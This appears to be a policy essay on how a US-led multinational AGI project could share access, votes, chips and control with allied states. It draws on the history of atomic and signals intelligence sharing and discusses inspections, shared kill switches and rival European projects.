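Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. China has tried for decades to build its own chip supply chain and has not caught up, which suggests that the United States could not quickly replace ASML either. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

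The value of electricity is less clear. Belfield argues that Canada, France and Scandinavia could offer cheap power, while Forethought thinks that power is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that supply could grow faster there. A host with spare power would still be useful if American sites faced long waits for grid connections.

Because an AGI project needs chips, the states that matter to it would differ from those that matter in signals intelligence. New Zealand earned its place in the Five Eyes partly by providing intercepts that the United States could not get otherwise, but it has nothing obviously comparable to offer in AI. Taiwan belongs to none of the "Eyes" groups but makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought nevertheless excludes Taiwan from the founding members, to make it easier for China to join later.

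A member's contribution also has to continue, as the history of two British-American partnerships shows. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against the other. They also promised that neither would use it against anyone else, or share information about it, without the other's consent. Britain formally consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. In March 1946 the two governments signed the signals intelligence agreement that still binds them. Five months later, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended nearly all nuclear sharing with Britain.

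Belfield notes that Britain and Canada had mainly contributed research and some scientists to an essentially American project. By 1946 the United States had that knowledge and needed little more from them, whereas Britain was still supplying new intercepts every day. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because Congress passed the Act without knowing about the secret Quebec Agreement. But full nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and again had something to offer.

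If each new model in a joint AGI project needs more chips, the Netherlands and South Korea will remain valuable partners, as Britain did in signals intelligence. A country that contributes mainly researchers risks being cut off, as Britain was from American nuclear weapons work in 1946. That risk is greater if AI takes over much of the research.

### Partial access and relative gains

Query access would probably be more useful than most intelligence reports. A member could use the model for medicine, engineering, translation or government paperwork. For much of this, a model six months behind the best would be good enough. An older model is not enough where a state needs a better model than its opponent. A bank defending its network with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's. Outer members might therefore accept delays on most uses if they got early access for defence.

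A project could also survive the leak of many answers and test results, but a theft of weights could be far more damaging. Suppose the project produces a better model every six months, and a rival steals the weights on the day a model is finished. If the rival needs two months to get them running, it is then level with the project for four months, until the next model arrives. If the rival has also stolen the training methods, it may be able to build the next model too, and the project may never regain its lead. The damage would be worse if the stolen model could do most AI research, because the rival could set thousands of copies to work on improving it.

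The Five Eyes survived the Snowden leak partly because even a leak that large did not let a rival reproduce everything they could do. Stealing an AGI might let a rival reproduce nearly everything the joint project could do. That is a strong argument for keeping weights and methods within a small circle, and also an argument against building the project before anyone can protect the weights.

Members of a joint AGI project are less likely than intelligence-sharing partners to care only about absolute gains. In the joining inequality, AGI should raise the weight a state gives to the gap between itself and the core, because that gap could decide who can coerce whom. Poland probably can't limit the gap much by staying out, since the core would build AGI anyway, but the Netherlands can slow the core down by withholding ASML's machines. The states with the most to offer therefore have the best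 reason to hold out for better terms, while those with the least may have to accept whatever the core offers.

### A lasting gap in power

Sweden received less intelligence than Britain but remained an independent country with its own army and industry. Critics of an unequal AGI project could reply that countries with less access to AGI might not keep that independence. If AGI can do most intellectual work, the states that control it might pull so far ahead in research, weapons and industry that others could no longer refuse their demands. Forethought warns that countries left out risk "total disempowerment", which is a reason to join on almost any terms. But a government that joins out of fear has not really accepted the unequal terms, and may cheat or leave when it gets the chance.

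The treaty could reduce the gap by guaranteeing access. The core could promise every member each new model within, say, 90 days of first using it, since a promise of "timely" access means little. It could also promise them a minimum share of the computing power to run it. Sharing the profits would also help. Forethought would reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally between them and half by population.

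Members could also vote on how the project uses its models. Under Forethought's plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. There are nine founders, so six must agree and any four can block a decision. The four chip-making states together could stop a release, and so could the four Five Eyes members other than the United States.

The two-thirds vote gives much less protection by itself. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. If companies and non-members did not vote, and unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 votes, or about 78 per cent, and could pass anything alone. Only the second condition would restrain it, and the draft treaty in the same note omits that condition.

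Countries outside the core can lose even a well-drafted right once the core no longer needs them. Britain gave up its right of consent over the use of the atomic bomb in January 1948. Members' votes on how the AGI is used carry the most weight while the project still depends on their chips and money, so members should settle the rules for a finished AGI before they have handed over most of what they can offer.

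### Checking what the core does

An outer member with query access cannot tell whether the core is training a secret model, favouring itself or using the shared model against other members. The intelligence partnerships never solved this problem. Denmark, for example, had little way of knowing whom the NSA was watching through Danish cables.

One safeguard is to put inspectors at the core's sites. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature, which would give each party a veto. A joint project would have to tell its members when it planned a run, how long the run would last, and what data and how much computing power it would use. A run would therefore be harder to hide than in a national project, at least at the shared sites, though the core could still build another site elsewhere.

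The core's questions to its finished model would be much harder to inspect. The Pentagon will not let a Dutch official read its questions about war plans. But even without seeing the questions, members could monitor how much of the shared computing power each country used for secret work. They might agree, for instance, to limit each country's secret work to a fifth of the total. Monitoring would not reveal misuse of a small share, but it would make it harder for the core to turn the whole project over to its armed forces unnoticed.

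Members also need someone to act on what inspectors find. For a purely American project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new models. The people who measure risks would work separately from those who manage them. In a joint project, the middle and outer circles could appoint some of the people in both groups. The core would want to vet these experts, but members should not let it choose them.

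### The pull of rival projects

Allies that dislike the terms may try to build their own AI. Days before the G7 lunch, Carney said the June cut-off showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. That month the Italian company Domyn announced Europa, an openly available model for all 24 official EU languages, which it described as frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) goes further, calling for a partnership of "bridge powers" before their dependence on others deepens.

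The most detailed estimate of what a serious rival would need comes from Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, many of them hired from American companies | $65 billion |
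| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy, grid improvements and access to foreign AI agents | $16 billion |

Leicht admits that these figures are guesses, and expects some readers to take them as proof that the rival project is impossible. The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea rely too heavily on American protection to be dependable partners, and Washington could offer any member a private deal to leave. The project would also need American chips. Leicht suggests protecting that supply by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other essential parts, but this would use the allies' best leverage on a very risky project.

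These difficulties are the best reply to the objection, because they mean most allies would probably gain more from a decent place in an American-led project than from a rival one. The rival European project would also have circles, since Leicht would let other countries contribute money in return for access "one rung below" that of the full members, without full votes. A Polish government that resented its place in the American project might end up in much the same position in the European one.

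Even a rival project that failed would use money and chips that the joint project could have had, and competition may push both to cut corners on safety. To prevent this, Forethought would bar members from training very large models outside the joint project without permission. The ban would give the project more time to test its models, but it would also take away the members' main alternative if the core treated them badly. A fairer version would lapse if the core broke its promises on access.

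### One state that can cut everyone off

The order of June 2026 showed that a dispute between one government and one company could cut off every ally. Shortly before a NATO summit the next month, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Europe was tired of waiting for Washington to decide which allies could use the most capable models for cyber work. If all of a joint project's computers were in the United States, Washington could still cut off its allies, whatever the treaty promised.

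Forethought proposes that the founding countries share control of the machines. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The weights would stay encrypted, and six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them, so the United States could not take the model by itself, at least until the founders had unlocked it. The other eight founders could unlock it without the United States and run it in their half of the data centres.

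This would be a strong guarantee if it worked, but it might not. The weights have to be unlocked somewhere before anyone can use the model, and a government that controls the building could try to copy them at that point. The switches also create a risk, because if each founder could use them alone, nine governments could cut everyone off instead of one. Requiring three to act together would reduce that danger, but would also make it slower to stop a member from seizing the project.

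The United States may not agree to any of this. Forethought suggests the country would gain money, talent, secure chip supplies and some protection against abuse of power at home. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, although Forethought concedes that many of the threats it lists are far from likely today. For a few weeks in 2026, US officials wanted to keep new models even from British testers. It is hard to imagine them giving eight other governments the power to run an American-built AGI without the United States.

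A more modest guarantee would be a period of notice. Suppose the guarded site in Norway needs a new key every day. If Washington stops sending them, Norway loses the model within a day. With keys that last 30 days, its hospitals and power companies would have a month to find a substitute, and its government would have a month to negotiate. But if Norway or a thief seized the site, the core would have to wait up to 30 days for the last key to expire. Longer-lasting keys would protect the host but increase the supplier's risk, so the two sides would have to bargain over how long the keys last.
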